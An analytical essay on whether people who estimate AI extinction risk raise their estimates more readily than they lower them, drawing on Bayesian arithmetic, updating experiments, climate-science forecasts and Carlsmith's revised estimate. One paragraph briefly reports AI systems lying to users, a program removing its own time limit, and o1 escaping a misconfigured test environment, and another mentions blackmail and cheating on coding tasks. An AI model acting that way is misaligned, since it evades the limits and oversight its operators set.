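# Do AI Risk Estimates Fall as Readily as They Rise? Evidence on Asymmetric Updating in the AI Safety Community

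## What asymmetric updating is and how it could be detected

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The term seems to date from a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk. It remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and several famous computer scientists began to warn publicly about AI. Interviewers now ask almost anyone with a view on AI for their p(doom). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said less than 0.01% in 2024. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, said 25% in 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says more than 95%.

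Critics claim that people who estimate AI risk raise their estimates on bad news but do not lower them on good news (the "ratchet claim"). This would be asymmetric updating, which means changing a belief more in response to evidence in one direction than to equally strong evidence in the other. Asymmetric updating is hard to detect mainly because it is hard to judge whether two pieces of evidence are equally strong.

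### What the numbers measure

Part of the spread in p(doom) comes from people answering different questions. In 2023 Paul Christiano, later head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave about 50% for humanity irreversibly ruining its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% for extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave more than 10% for extinction within the next decade. Others set no date, or answer assuming that someone builds a superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, gives above 50% on his own impression and 10–20% once he takes everything into account, including other people's views. An interviewer who records one of these in one year and the other in the next will report a large revision that never happened. A real revision can also go unrecorded. Jan Leike,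 an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has given 10–90%, and he could change his mind a great deal without leaving that range.

Even two people who agree on the event and the date may mean different things by 25%. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) uses a six-sided die to separate randomness from ignorance. Someone who has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, might reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, the share among the sides she has seen. But the die could have a star on as few as one side or as many as four. Lohn would have experts report three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. A p(doom) of 25% could then stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0], a settled judgement, or for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], a guess from near-total ignorance. Anyone who studies revisions needs to know which it is, because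 only the person guessing from ignorance should expect her number to swing widely as evidence arrives.

### The ratchet claim and its mirror image

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a recent version of the accusation in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written for their AI company Mechanize. They criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. They write that neither man predicted that language models as capable as today's would be easy to make friendly, and that when this happened, both "consistently argued that their theories were always compatible with the new evidence". Strictly, that is a charge of unfalsifiability, and a theory compatible with every observation should leave p(doom) unchanged. But Barnett and colleagues also report that the book's online appendix lists six kinds of AI misbehaviour, including blackmail and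 cheating on coding tasks, as exactly what the theory predicts. The charge becomes one of asymmetric updating if misbehaviour supports the theory and good behaviour leaves it untouched, because the estimate can then only go up.

Politicians make the complaint more loosely. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports a post in which Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because five American companies were competing closely and so no single model dominated, though he allowed that this could change. If he was right about the competition, that is good news about one route to disaster, in which a single system gets far ahead of all the others. How far it should lower someone's p(doom) depends on how much of their estimate came from that route. A person who feared many competing systems would have no reason to change their estimate.

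People worried about AI make the opposite complaint about optimists, that warning signs don't make them more worried. *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists behaviors that people in 2010 would have counted as signs of a dangerous AI: lying to its users, doing things its makers never wanted, editing its own code, or hacking its way out of a testing environment. All of these have since happened in some form. A program from the Japanese startup Sakana rewrote its own code to remove a time limit. In a hacking exercise, testers mistakenly left the target file inaccessible, and OpenAI's o1 model reached it through a misconfigured part of the computer. On close inspection, each event looked like a dull software fault, and hardly anyone grew more worried. The essay concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it", but concedes that not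 worrying may have been the right response each time.

Both complaints depend on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A friendly chatbot is strong evidence of safety only if chatbots headed for disaster would probably have been unfriendly by now. People with a high p(doom) deny that they would have been. The LessWrong post *Suppose AI assistants similar to Claude transform the economy. Now what?* argues that the good behaviour of Claude, Anthropic's language model, does not answer the main worry, and a commenter adds that most of the danger comes from much more powerful systems a few years later. On that view, Claude's good behaviour is weak evidence and justifies only a small revision. An optimist can make the same argument about o1's escape. Because the two sides disagree about the strength of the evidence,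 neither can show that the other updates asymmetrically by pointing to how little it revised its estimate.

### What an unbiased record looks like

Probability theory offers a partial way round this. A person's present probability must equal the average of her possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Yudkowsky, of all people, popularised this rule in the post *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. It takes one line to derive. Write H for the catastrophe and E for some piece of news that may or may not arrive:

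P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The left side is her probability today, and the right side is the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow. She can think a rise more likely than a fall, as long as the possible fall is correspondingly larger. According to LessWrong's entry on *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a high chance of weak evidence in one direction is balanced by a low chance of strong evidence in the other.

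Suppose a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. She expects, with 90% probability, alarming news that will raise her estimate to 11%, and otherwise news that will lower it to 1%. Her expectations are consistent with her current estimate, because the average is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10. By Bayes' rule, these figures imply that she thinks the alarming news would arrive in 99% of the worlds that end in catastrophe and in 89% of the worlds that do not. Since she thinks the news is likely in both cases, its absence is much stronger evidence for her than its arrival.

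Among many such researchers, each following a separate question, nine in ten will revise upward even though all of them are honest. A critic who counts upward revisions therefore has no evidence of asymmetric updating until he also measures their sizes. (The same arithmetic limits how likely a large rise can be, so nobody can consistently think it more than 50% likely that her estimate will double.) If the researchers all follow the same event, the count is even weaker evidence, because the whole group has a 90% chance of rising together and otherwise drops together. The revisions of a thousand people who watched the release of GPT-4 therefore provide little more evidence than a single trial.

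Suppose a second researcher has the fault that critics allege. On bad news she raises her estimate to 11%, as she should, but on good news she lowers it only to 8% when the evidence warrants 1%. Her average is then 10.7%, so her estimate drifts upward by about 0.7 points a round on average. Nine times out of ten the news is bad, and her estimate matches that of her unbiased colleague. The bias shows only when the news is good, so a record made up of bad years provides very little evidence about whether she has it.

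Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), put evidence for and against on one scale, because equally strong evidence shifts them by the same amount whatever the starting probability. The bad news in the example warrants a change of +0.11 and the good news a change of −2.40, which is more than twenty times as large. The biased researcher moves by only −0.25 on the good news, about a tenth of what it warrants. Conservation of expected evidence holds for probabilities but not for log-odds, and the honest researcher's average revision in log-odds is −0.14. An analyst who averaged her log-odds revisions would therefore wrongly conclude that she was biased towards optimism.

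### Two tests

The direct test for a ratchet is to check whether revisions, measured in probability, average to zero. This test doesn't require agreement about likelihood ratios, but it does require many independent questions, and p(doom) is only one. Researchers could come closer by recording forecasts on many smaller AI questions that depend on separate events. Alternatively, they could ask each forecaster in advance how likely she thinks each possible outcome is and what her estimate would be after it. If she names several results that would raise her estimate but none that would lower it, her answers are inconsistent before any outcome is known. If she does name a result that would lower it and that result occurs, researchers can check whether she lowers her estimate as she said she would.

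*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives another test from the same rule. It measures how much a person changes her mind by adding up the squares of her revisions, and it measures her uncertainty as p(1−p), where p is the probability she assigns. Uncertainty is therefore greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Someone who keeps changing her mind for good reasons should, on average, end up more certain. For an ideal Bayesian, the expected sum of squared revisions equals the expected fall in p(1−p). This is because, when a belief goes from p to q, the squared revision minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p−1)(p−q), which averages zero whenever the average q is p.

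The researcher at 10% passes the test. Her expected squared movement is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.09² = 0.0009. Her uncertainty starts at 0.09 and becomes 0.0979 after bad news or 0.0099 after good news. The probability-weighted average is 0.0891, so her uncertainty is also expected to fall by 0.0009. The table compares her with the researcher who discounts good news and with an optimist who ignores bad news. The last column is positive when an estimate moves too much for the certainty gained and negative when it moves too little.

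| Researcher, starting at 10% | After bad news (90% likely) | After good news (10% likely) | Average | Movement minus fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 11% | 1% | 10% | 0 |
| Discounts good news | 11% | 8% | 10.7% | +0.0056 |
| Ignores bad news | 10% | 1% | 9.1% | −0.0072 |

The middle row shows the limits of the method. Augenblick and Rabin associate a positive result with overreaction or with neglect of prior knowledge, but this researcher's only error was reacting too little to good news. She scores positive because her estimate drifted towards 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. With the same habit, she would score negative if she had started at 90%, and would always score zero if she had started at exactly 50%. The test is designed to detect overreaction and underreaction, and it cannot show whether someone is biased towards higher or lower estimates. Augenblick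 and Rabin note that other tests are better suited to detecting a drift towards one particular answer.

The test also needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only where the squared movements add up to at least 3. A revision from 5% to 10% contributes 0.0025, so reaching that threshold would take 1,200 such revisions. One person's record will rarely be enough to fail the test. Someone starting from 10% would have to move between 10% and 90% three times before an analyst could conclude with 95% confidence that she was not updating as a Bayesian. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters of geopolitical events, they found about 20% more movement than the gain in certainty justified. Excess movement in AI risk estimates would need to exceed that figure before it suggested anything peculiar to the field.

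A common error can also produce a ratchet in people who have no leaning. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Suppose the researcher at 10% does the same, moving to 12% on the weak bad news and to 4% on the strong good news. Her average is then 11.2%. If the good news were frequent and weak instead, the same error would lower her estimate. It is debatable which pattern describes AI. Millions of people use chatbots every day without harm, which looks like frequent, weak good news, and in that case the error should be making people too calm.

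### Innocent explanations

Four other things can make risk estimates rise over time even if people update without bias. The simplest is bad news. If most results over several years are alarming, unbiased estimates will keep rising, and a critic who treats the rise itself as bias has assumed that the results deserved no weight. One check is to look at informed people with no attachment to the conclusion. If their estimates moved as far in log-odds as those of people worried about AI risk, the news probably explains the rise.

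A researcher may also change her estimate because she finds that the old one was wrong given the evidence she already had. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith partly explained his move from 5% to more than 10% this way. Conservation of expected evidence describes how a consistent person responds to new evidence, so it doesn't cover the correction of an inconsistency. Still, across a large group, such corrections should raise some estimates and lower others. If everyone in a field keeps finding that their old estimates were too low, there should be some explanation for why the original mistakes were all in the same direction.

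Selection effects change a field's average risk estimate through who enters, leaves or speaks. For example, a hundred researchers who all put the risk at 10% might interpret an ambiguous result differently, so that fifty go up to 15% and fifty go down to 5%. If the fifty with lower estimates then leave because other work seems more pressing, a survey of the field would show a rise from 10% to 15%, even though the average among the original hundred is still 10%. Only a study that follows the same people, including those who leave, can rule this out.

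A company may tighten its safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger, and AI developers issue precautionary ratings for the same reason. In Lohn's terms, the catastrophe has become more plausible, or has stayed plausible, while the evidence for it is no stronger. An observer who treats each new precaution as a higher p(doom) will conclude that the group's estimates rise but don't fall, even though its beliefs have not changed.

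### Dangers nobody had thought of

All of this assumes that the researcher could have listed the possibilities beforehand, and often she could not. She may learn of a way for AI training to go wrong that had never occurred to her, and Bayes' rule only moves probability among possibilities she had already considered. Her old estimates do not constrain her new ones in the usual way, because her average could not have included a future she was unable to describe.

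Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, worked out what consistency requires when she learns of a new possibility. Under their rule, the possibilities she already knew become less likely to make room for the new one, but their relative odds stay fixed. Say she had 90% on survival and 10% on disaster by a known route, then hears of a new failure mode and gives it 5%. Survival falls to 85.5% and the known route to 9.5%, still nine to one, and her p(doom) rises to 14.5%. This increase follows the rule, but the rule does not set the 5%, which largely determines the size of the increase.

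If a person's p(doom) is p, a newly conceived danger with weight d raises it by d × (1−p), and a newly conceived route to survival with the same weight lowers it by d × p. When p is 10% and d is 5%, the danger adds 4.5 percentage points and the route to survival subtracts 0.5. So a person with a low estimate could see it keep rising even if she learned of dangers and escapes at the same rate, while the estimate of a person at 90% would tend to fall.

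This depends on treating a safeguard as a separate possibility, which is often wrong. A safeguard against a known danger changes what the danger leads to. Karni and Vierø allow for such discoveries as new links between acts and consequences. If the researcher learns of a technique that would stop half of the disasters she already feared, she can keep the odds of the danger arising at one to nine and cut her p(doom) from 10% to 5%. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the model so that a discovery can also rule out possibilities a person had taken seriously. Growing awareness can therefore lower an estimate, but it is hard to check when someone uses it as an excuse for raising one. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, a comment on the original paper, Chambers and Hayashi (2018) show that the model permits arbitrary reversals in people's preferences over their available actions when they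 learn of new consequences.

Nobody seems to have published a count that shows whether the list of dangers really grows faster than the list of safeguards. There is some reason to expect that it does. Finding failure modes is much of what safety researchers do, and a new one gets a name and a paper. Many safeguards have no name. Barnett and colleagues credit the growing controllability of OpenAI's models to a long series of patches rather than to any discovery, and few people count patches. A count of named ideas would therefore exaggerate the growth of dangers relative to safeguards.

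The exemption is also temporary. A researcher who has met five unforeseen dangers in five years has good reason to expect a sixth, and she can account for it in her estimate now without knowing what it is. Once she does, conservation of expected evidence applies again. A sixth danger should raise her estimate only to the extent that she was unsure one would appear or that it is worse than she had allowed for, and a year without one should lower her estimate.

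## How people take good and bad news: laboratory experiments and climate science

In a laboratory, experimenters can set the strength of each piece of news, which removes the dispute over likelihood ratios that makes AI researchers so hard to judge. Economists and psychologists have used such experiments to study motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. The best-known experiments found that people respond more to good news than to bad. If that held for everyone and every subject, AI risk estimates would tend to drift downwards, and the ratchet claim would describe people who reason in the opposite way from most people. But other researchers dispute the finding, and the conclusion people want to reach is not always the optimistic one.

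### Feedback about intelligence and looks

In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle and colleagues gave 656 undergraduates an IQ test and tracked how well each student thought she had done relative to the others. The students then received feedback with a known error rate, so the experimenters could calculate how much each message should change their beliefs. For example, if a student thinks it 50% likely that she is in the top half, and each message is right three times in four, a good message should raise her estimate to 75% and a bad one should lower it to 25%. If she moves to 70% after a good message but only to 40% after a bad one, the strength of the evidence can't explain the difference, because both messages are equally reliable.

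In the published version of *Managing Self-Confidence*, the students gave substantially more weight to positive feedback than to negative, and they changed their beliefs too little overall. Both errors were much weaker in a control experiment in which nobody's ego was at stake, so poor arithmetic alone cannot explain them.

In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) gave people feedback on their intelligence and their beauty. After good news, people revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. After bad news, they discounted its strength, their revisions became much harder to predict, and they were averse to learning more. In a neutral control, the direction of the news made no difference. The aversion matters because avoiding evidence can bias an estimate, just as misreading it can. A researcher who read every alarming paper and skipped the reassuring ones could weigh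 each paper correctly and still overestimate AI risk, unless she allowed for what she had skipped.

Not everyone gets this result. The economist Alexander Coutts compared news about people's own qualities, news with money at stake, and news they had no reason to care about. People updated asymmetrically in all three settings, with no difference found between the neutral setting and the other two. Wishful thinking cannot explain the asymmetry in the neutral setting, where people had no preferred outcome. A general error in handling evidence, such as the overreaction to weak signals that Augenblick and colleagues measured, is a better candidate.

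### Risks to oneself

The most famous evidence for optimistic updating comes from a task that Sharot, Korn and Dolan used in 2011. Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*. A participant sees a short description of an unpleasant event, such as burglary or card fraud, and estimates how likely it is to happen to her. She then sees the average probability for people of her age, location and social background. After 40 events, she estimates each probability again. An average below her first estimate counts as good news, and an average above it counts as bad news. Across many studies, participants moved their estimates further towards the average when the news was good.

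Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that this method makes unbiased people look optimistic, because the experimenter asks participants about their own risk and then shows them the average risk. Suppose a woman puts the average risk of burglary at 30% and her own at 15%, because she has a good alarm. By her estimates, the odds of a burglary at her home are about 0.41 times the average odds. She learns nothing new about the alarm from the true average, so if she were unbiased she would apply the same ratio to the new figure. The table shows the result for four possible averages, spaced evenly around the 30% she expected.

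| Average shown | Compared with the 30% she expected | Her correct new estimate | Experimenter's label | Recorded change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 points better | 4.4% | Good news | +10.6 |
| 20% | 10 points better | 9.3% | Bad news | −5.7 |
| 40% | 10 points worse | 21.5% | Bad news | +6.5 |
| 50% | 20 points worse | 29.2% | Bad news | +14.2 |

An average of 20% is lower than she expected, so she rightly lowers her estimate. But 20% is above her own estimate of 15%, so the experimenter labels it bad news and records that she moved the wrong way. Over the four cases, she seems to move 10.6 points on good news and only 5.0 on bad news, even though she updated correctly each time.

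A person who thinks she is at higher risk than average would show the opposite pattern. The errors would cancel if such people were equally common, but often they are not. If an illness with an average risk of 10% strikes every carrier of a gene and no one else, and everyone knows whether she is a carrier, nine people in ten can correctly say that they are safer than average. Harris and Hahn made a related point in 2011 about older research in which people compared their own risks with other people's. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, ran five studies that controlled for such artefacts and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people overestimated severe outcomes relative to neutral ones, a pessimistic error. These studies did not test how people revise their estimates, so they are stronger evidence against general optimism than against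 the updating result.

Defenders of the result reasonably reply that an experimenter can also ask the participant to estimate the average, and label the news as good or bad by comparison with that estimate. In the burglary example, the 20% case then becomes good news, and the unbiased woman moves 8.1 points on good news and 10.4 on bad, so she looks slightly pessimistic. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, found that people still favoured good news about themselves under different definitions of good news. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, add that people also favour good news about pleasant events, where good news means a higher number, so the bias cannot be just a preference for lowering numbers. Burton and colleagues reported in 2022 that the same bias appears for neutral events, which would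 have suggested an artefact, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports that this finding did not replicate. The bias about personal risks is probably real, though much of the defence comes from the group that made it famous.

It is less clear that the bias extends to questions like p(doom). In their 2014 study, Garrett and Sharot also asked people about risks to the population as a whole. People again updated asymmetrically, but this time their prior beliefs could explain the asymmetry without a preference for good news. Human extinction would kill the forecaster too, but p(doom) is an estimate of the risk to everyone, and the laboratory evidence of optimism is weakest for estimates of that kind.

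### What happens under threat

The bias may also depend on how safe people feel. Garrett and colleagues told 19 people that they would soon give a speech on a surprise topic while a panel of staff judged them live. The experimenters showed them the room where the panel would sit and gave them 30 seconds to attempt six hard math problems. Another 16 people got easy problems and expected only to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Everyone then did the task with the 40 unpleasant events, and the speech never took place.

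The calm group showed the usual bias, but the threatened group did not. Threatened people responded more to bad news than calm people did, and about equally to good news. Those whose self-reported anxiety and skin conductance (a measure of bodily arousal) rose most also responded most to bad news. Shah's objection is weaker here, because the experimenters assigned people to the groups at random and the same artefact should affect both. The threat was unrelated to burglary or card fraud, so it seems to have changed how people handled bad news in general.

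Garrett and colleagues then gave an online version of the task to firefighters in Colorado while they were on shift waiting for calls. Twenty-eight completed it. The more anxious a firefighter felt, the smaller his bias towards good news (a correlation of −0.51), and in one analysis the more anxious men also gave less weight to good news.

In the controlled experiment, threat removed a bias towards good news but did not produce a significant bias towards bad news, which the ratchet claim requires. An AI researcher who is frightened by her subject may well give bad news more weight than a relaxed outsider does, but on this evidence she might be the more accurate of the two.

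Having a dangerous job did not make the firefighters pessimists either. As a group, they still moved about 9.5 percentage points more on good news than on bad. How a firefighter updated depended on how anxious he felt that day, and nobody has shown that AI safety researchers feel anxious while they work. Garrett and colleagues suggest that prolonged threat could lead to lasting pessimism, noting that people with major depression respond more to bad news than healthy people do. Neither experiment tested this hypothesis, which concerns illness.

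### When bad news is welcome

In all these experiments, good news means that things will go well for the participant, but a person can have a stake in things going badly. A voter who dislikes the government may take some satisfaction in a rise in crime, because it shows that she was right.

A researcher who has spent ten years warning that AI systems will deceive their makers might read a careful study that finds less deception than she predicted. The finding is good news for her own safety, but it also suggests that she misjudged the central question of her career, and her reputation and perhaps her funding depend on that judgement. In the experiments on intelligence, Möbius's students discounted evidence that they were less clever than they had hoped, and she might discount the study for much the same reason. If she does, her p(doom) will stay too high because of the same mechanism that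 makes other people too optimistic. The mechanism applies equally to an engineer who has told the public for ten years that AI is harmless and then sees evidence of danger.

So motivated reasoning does not by itself predict which way anyone's risk estimate will err. A researcher has a motive to believe that she will survive and a motive to believe that she was right, and these experiments did not test which is stronger. A critic who uses motivated reasoning to explain why estimates rise more readily than they fall has to show that the second motive is usually stronger. A study could compare people who have publicly committed to an estimate with people who hold the same estimate privately. If reputation is the cause, the first group should be slower to lower their estimates when good news arrives.

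### Climate science and the charge of alarmism

Climate science has faced the same accusation for longer. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, describe how sceptics accused climate scientists of exaggerating threats to gain media attention and research money. Unlike p(doom), many climate predictions can be compared with measurements within a few years, so researchers could check whether the estimates were too high.

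Freudenburg and Muselli (2010), in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*, expected consensus estimates of climate change to be too low. They took the idea from the historian Paul Hirt, who studied official estimates of how much timber loggers could sustainably cut on American public land. The timber industry hired experts to attack any research that pointed to less logging and left the optimistic research alone. The accepted estimates ended up more than twice as high as later work supported, although the scientists may have believed throughout that they were being fair. Freudenburg and Muselli reasoned that attacks from fossil-fuel interests would have the same effect on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. If so, later findings should mostly be worse than the consensus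 at the time.

To avoid relying on the IPCC's own choice of evidence, they searched four American newspapers (the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*) for news stories about new scientific findings. An earlier study had shown that these papers tended to present climate science as disputed, so any slant should have worked against the hypothesis. The search covered the two hottest and two coldest months of each year from 1998 to 2002 and of 2008. Of the 137 stories, 117 reported that climate change or its effects were worse than expected, 15 that they were about as expected, and 5 that they were better. The pattern was much the same in both periods.

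The ratio of more than twenty to one comes from newspapers, which are a poor source for it because "worse than scientists thought" makes a better headline than "about what scientists thought", as Freudenburg and Muselli partly concede. Their safeguard is also weaker than it looks, because a slant in coverage of the dispute may not carry over to the science stories they counted. They explain that policy stories quote political opponents for balance while science stories quote other scientists, and that different journalists often write them. They also counted articles rather than studies, so one alarming result reported in several newspapers could be counted several times. Counting only the direction of each revision leaves out its size, which the average-revision test requires. Freudenburg and Muselli call their study an initial test and ask readers to treat it with caution.

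Brysse and colleagues have better evidence, because they reviewed comparisons of IPCC projections with what later happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank much faster than the models had simulated. Temperature projections were more accurate, and the rise of 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990 was within the projected range, near the top.

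The sea-level case shows how honest estimates can rise repeatedly. Suppose that the true rate is 3.3 mm a year, and that scientists start at 2.0 and close a third of the remaining gap with each new batch of data. They will publish 2.4, then 2.7, then 2.9. The published figures alone would look like a ratchet, yet all of them are too low. The scientists are being too cautious, because once they can predict that the next revision will be upwards, they should already have made it. An upward run in AI risk estimates could have the same cause, but we can't check those estimates against a direct measurement, as tide gauges allow for sea level.

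Brysse and colleagues propose that scientists err "on the side of least drama". Restraint is a professional virtue in science, so scientists ask for stronger evidence for dramatic conclusions than for dull ones. Outside criticism also makes them more cautious. In 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was unusually warm and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of trying to create a panic, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

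When the IPCC prepared its 2007 report, parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models had indicated. The IPCC left possible acceleration of the ice flow out of its figures and projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres. Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* attributes such underestimation partly to the pressure on scientists to speak with one voice. Nearly all the experts agreed that the ice sheet could disintegrate, but some thought the danger was remote and others thought it might be near.

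There are objections to this argument too. Brysse and colleagues examined a small number of predictions, and the reviews they relied on used much of the same data. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming and a faster rise in sea level than later occurred. A group that leaves out a process it cannot model may be admitting ignorance rather than avoiding drama. Brysse and colleagues accept that each case may have several causes, and that they cannot yet know whether the 2007 sea-level figures were too low.

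More recent work suggests that cautious technical estimates can still be presented in an alarming way. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from all six rounds of IPCC reports and from ten American and British news outlets. The IPCC's summaries for policymakers leaned towards the severe end of the technical summaries they were based on, and the news outlets leaned further. Both stayed within the accepted scientific ranges and mostly just emphasised the higher figures. The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, puts the shift in the IPCC summaries at 4 to 13% of the largest possible distortion, with another 5 to 9% from the press. This further weakens Freudenburg and Muselli's count, because a press that prefers the severe end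 of the range will print more stories in which things are worse than expected. For the same reason, the estimates that reach the headlines may be a poor guide to what AI researchers think.

Climate scientists do sometimes revise their estimates downwards. In 2026 a revision of the IPCC's scenarios treated the high-emissions pathway RCP8.5 as less plausible, and critics used this as proof that the earlier warnings had been false. *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, by Media Matters, a campaign group on the other side of the argument, quotes the editors of *National Review* calling the scenario "out-of-date and flawed" and describes Fox News programmes that used the change to attack climate spending. A scientist who expects this treatment has good reason to keep her first estimate low, but also a reason not to lower a high estimate she has already published.

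## Joseph Carlsmith's estimate, from 5% to more than 10%

Joseph Carlsmith published the six probabilities he multiplied to get his estimate, and he later explained why he raised it. Most people who state a p(doom) give only a number, without showing how they reached it. Carlsmith wrote the original report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examines one route to existential catastrophe, which he defines as the ruin of humanity's long-term potential. In this scenario, people lose control of AI systems that are trying to gain power. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They also make plans and understand how power over people would help those plans succeed. Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability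 that assumes the earlier premises are true, so the product is the probability that all six are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
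| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that could happen even if one of the premises were false, but he told readers to treat all the numbers as tentative. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and when he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also warned that most of the people he talked to about AI already worried about it, as he did.

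### New evidence or an old mistake

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to above 10%, higher than it had previously gone in any mood. He explained why in an essay the following year. Dividing his original 5% by 65% gives a risk of about 8% in a world where the systems exist. His estimate therefore implied that, if he were faced with machines that outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would avoid catastrophe. When he imagined that situation, he expected to be much more frightened than that confidence would suggest.

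He could have noticed this without any new events in the world. If he had also become certain, between 2021 and 2022, that someone would build such systems by 2070, the probability of the first premise would have risen from 65% to 100% and the product from 5.1% to 7.9%. So shorter timelines could have taken him past 10% only if he also came to think the systems were more dangerous, perhaps because there would be less time to make them safe.

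Still, an inconsistency doesn't show which of the two beliefs is wrong. Carlsmith could have kept the 8% and decided that his imagined fear was excessive, as someone with a phobia of flying should. He discusses that comparison and admits that the choice is a judgement call. He sides with his future self, who will have seen more, and accepts that if he one day meets such a machine and finds that it isn't so scary, his earlier fear was the mistake. That is fair in principle, but it is probably easier to imagine being terrified by a superintelligence than being unimpressed by one, so the exercise may tend to push estimates up.

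Carlsmith doesn't rule out that he had also received new evidence. To justify a move from 5% to 10%, the evidence would have to be about 2.1 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and a year of AI news might contain that much. He asks himself whether it did and answers "Maybe". His other explanation is that he was simply wrong, and he writes that it is "Best to just say oops, and to try to be righter."

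### How far an estimate can be expected to rise

According to the essay, a consistent person should also never give more than a 1/x chance to her probability later rising x-fold. The 50% limit on a doubling, which follows from conservation of expected evidence, is one case of this rule, and the limit on a tenfold rise is 10%. If she is at 5% but sees a 60% chance of one day being at 10%, her average future estimate must be at least 6%, which is inconsistent with her current 5%, because no estimate can be below zero.

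Carlsmith could have given a doubling a 50% chance in 2021 only if he expected his estimate to fall to zero otherwise. If the best news he could hope for would have halved his estimate to 2.5%, he could have given a doubling at most a one-in-three chance. A doubling is therefore mildly surprising in one honest person, but far too common to show that he was biased.

The 1/x rule limits the size of an expected rise, but you can still sometimes predict which way your estimate will probably move. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example he credits to Katja Grace, another AI risk researcher. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downriver. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is now 8%. If there isn't one, a sign a mile ahead will tell you so. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and your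 estimate will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will see the sign and your estimate will drop to zero. The average is still 8%, even though you can predict that you will probably become more worried and then most likely survive.

Someone who expects powerful AI and thinks it has a small chance of killing everyone may be in the same position. Each year without a collapse in AI progress is like a stretch of river without a sign. On Carlsmith's original numbers, this reasoning would justify a gradual rise from 5.1% to at most 7.9%.

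The example also assumes that the traveller can't hear from a distance how big the waterfall is. Carlsmith thinks there will be some clues about AI's dangers in advance, and that researchers should search for them. A person should usually expect such clues to lead her towards what she already believes. In most situations, then, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% should expect to grow calmer, and if she keeps growing more worried, she has reason to doubt her earlier estimate. Carlsmith wishes he had asked himself in 2021 whether he really expected to be reassured.

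He attributes the mistake to distant dangers feeling abstract. Suppose a woman thinks it 80% likely that the next major AI model will be alarmingly clever. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. The model turns out as clever as she predicted, but now that she can talk to it, she feels the danger and raises her estimate to 50%. If 50% is the right response, her earlier estimate should have been 42% (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10). Carlsmith recognises something like this in himself, because he had expected language models to improve quickly and was still surprised when he used them.

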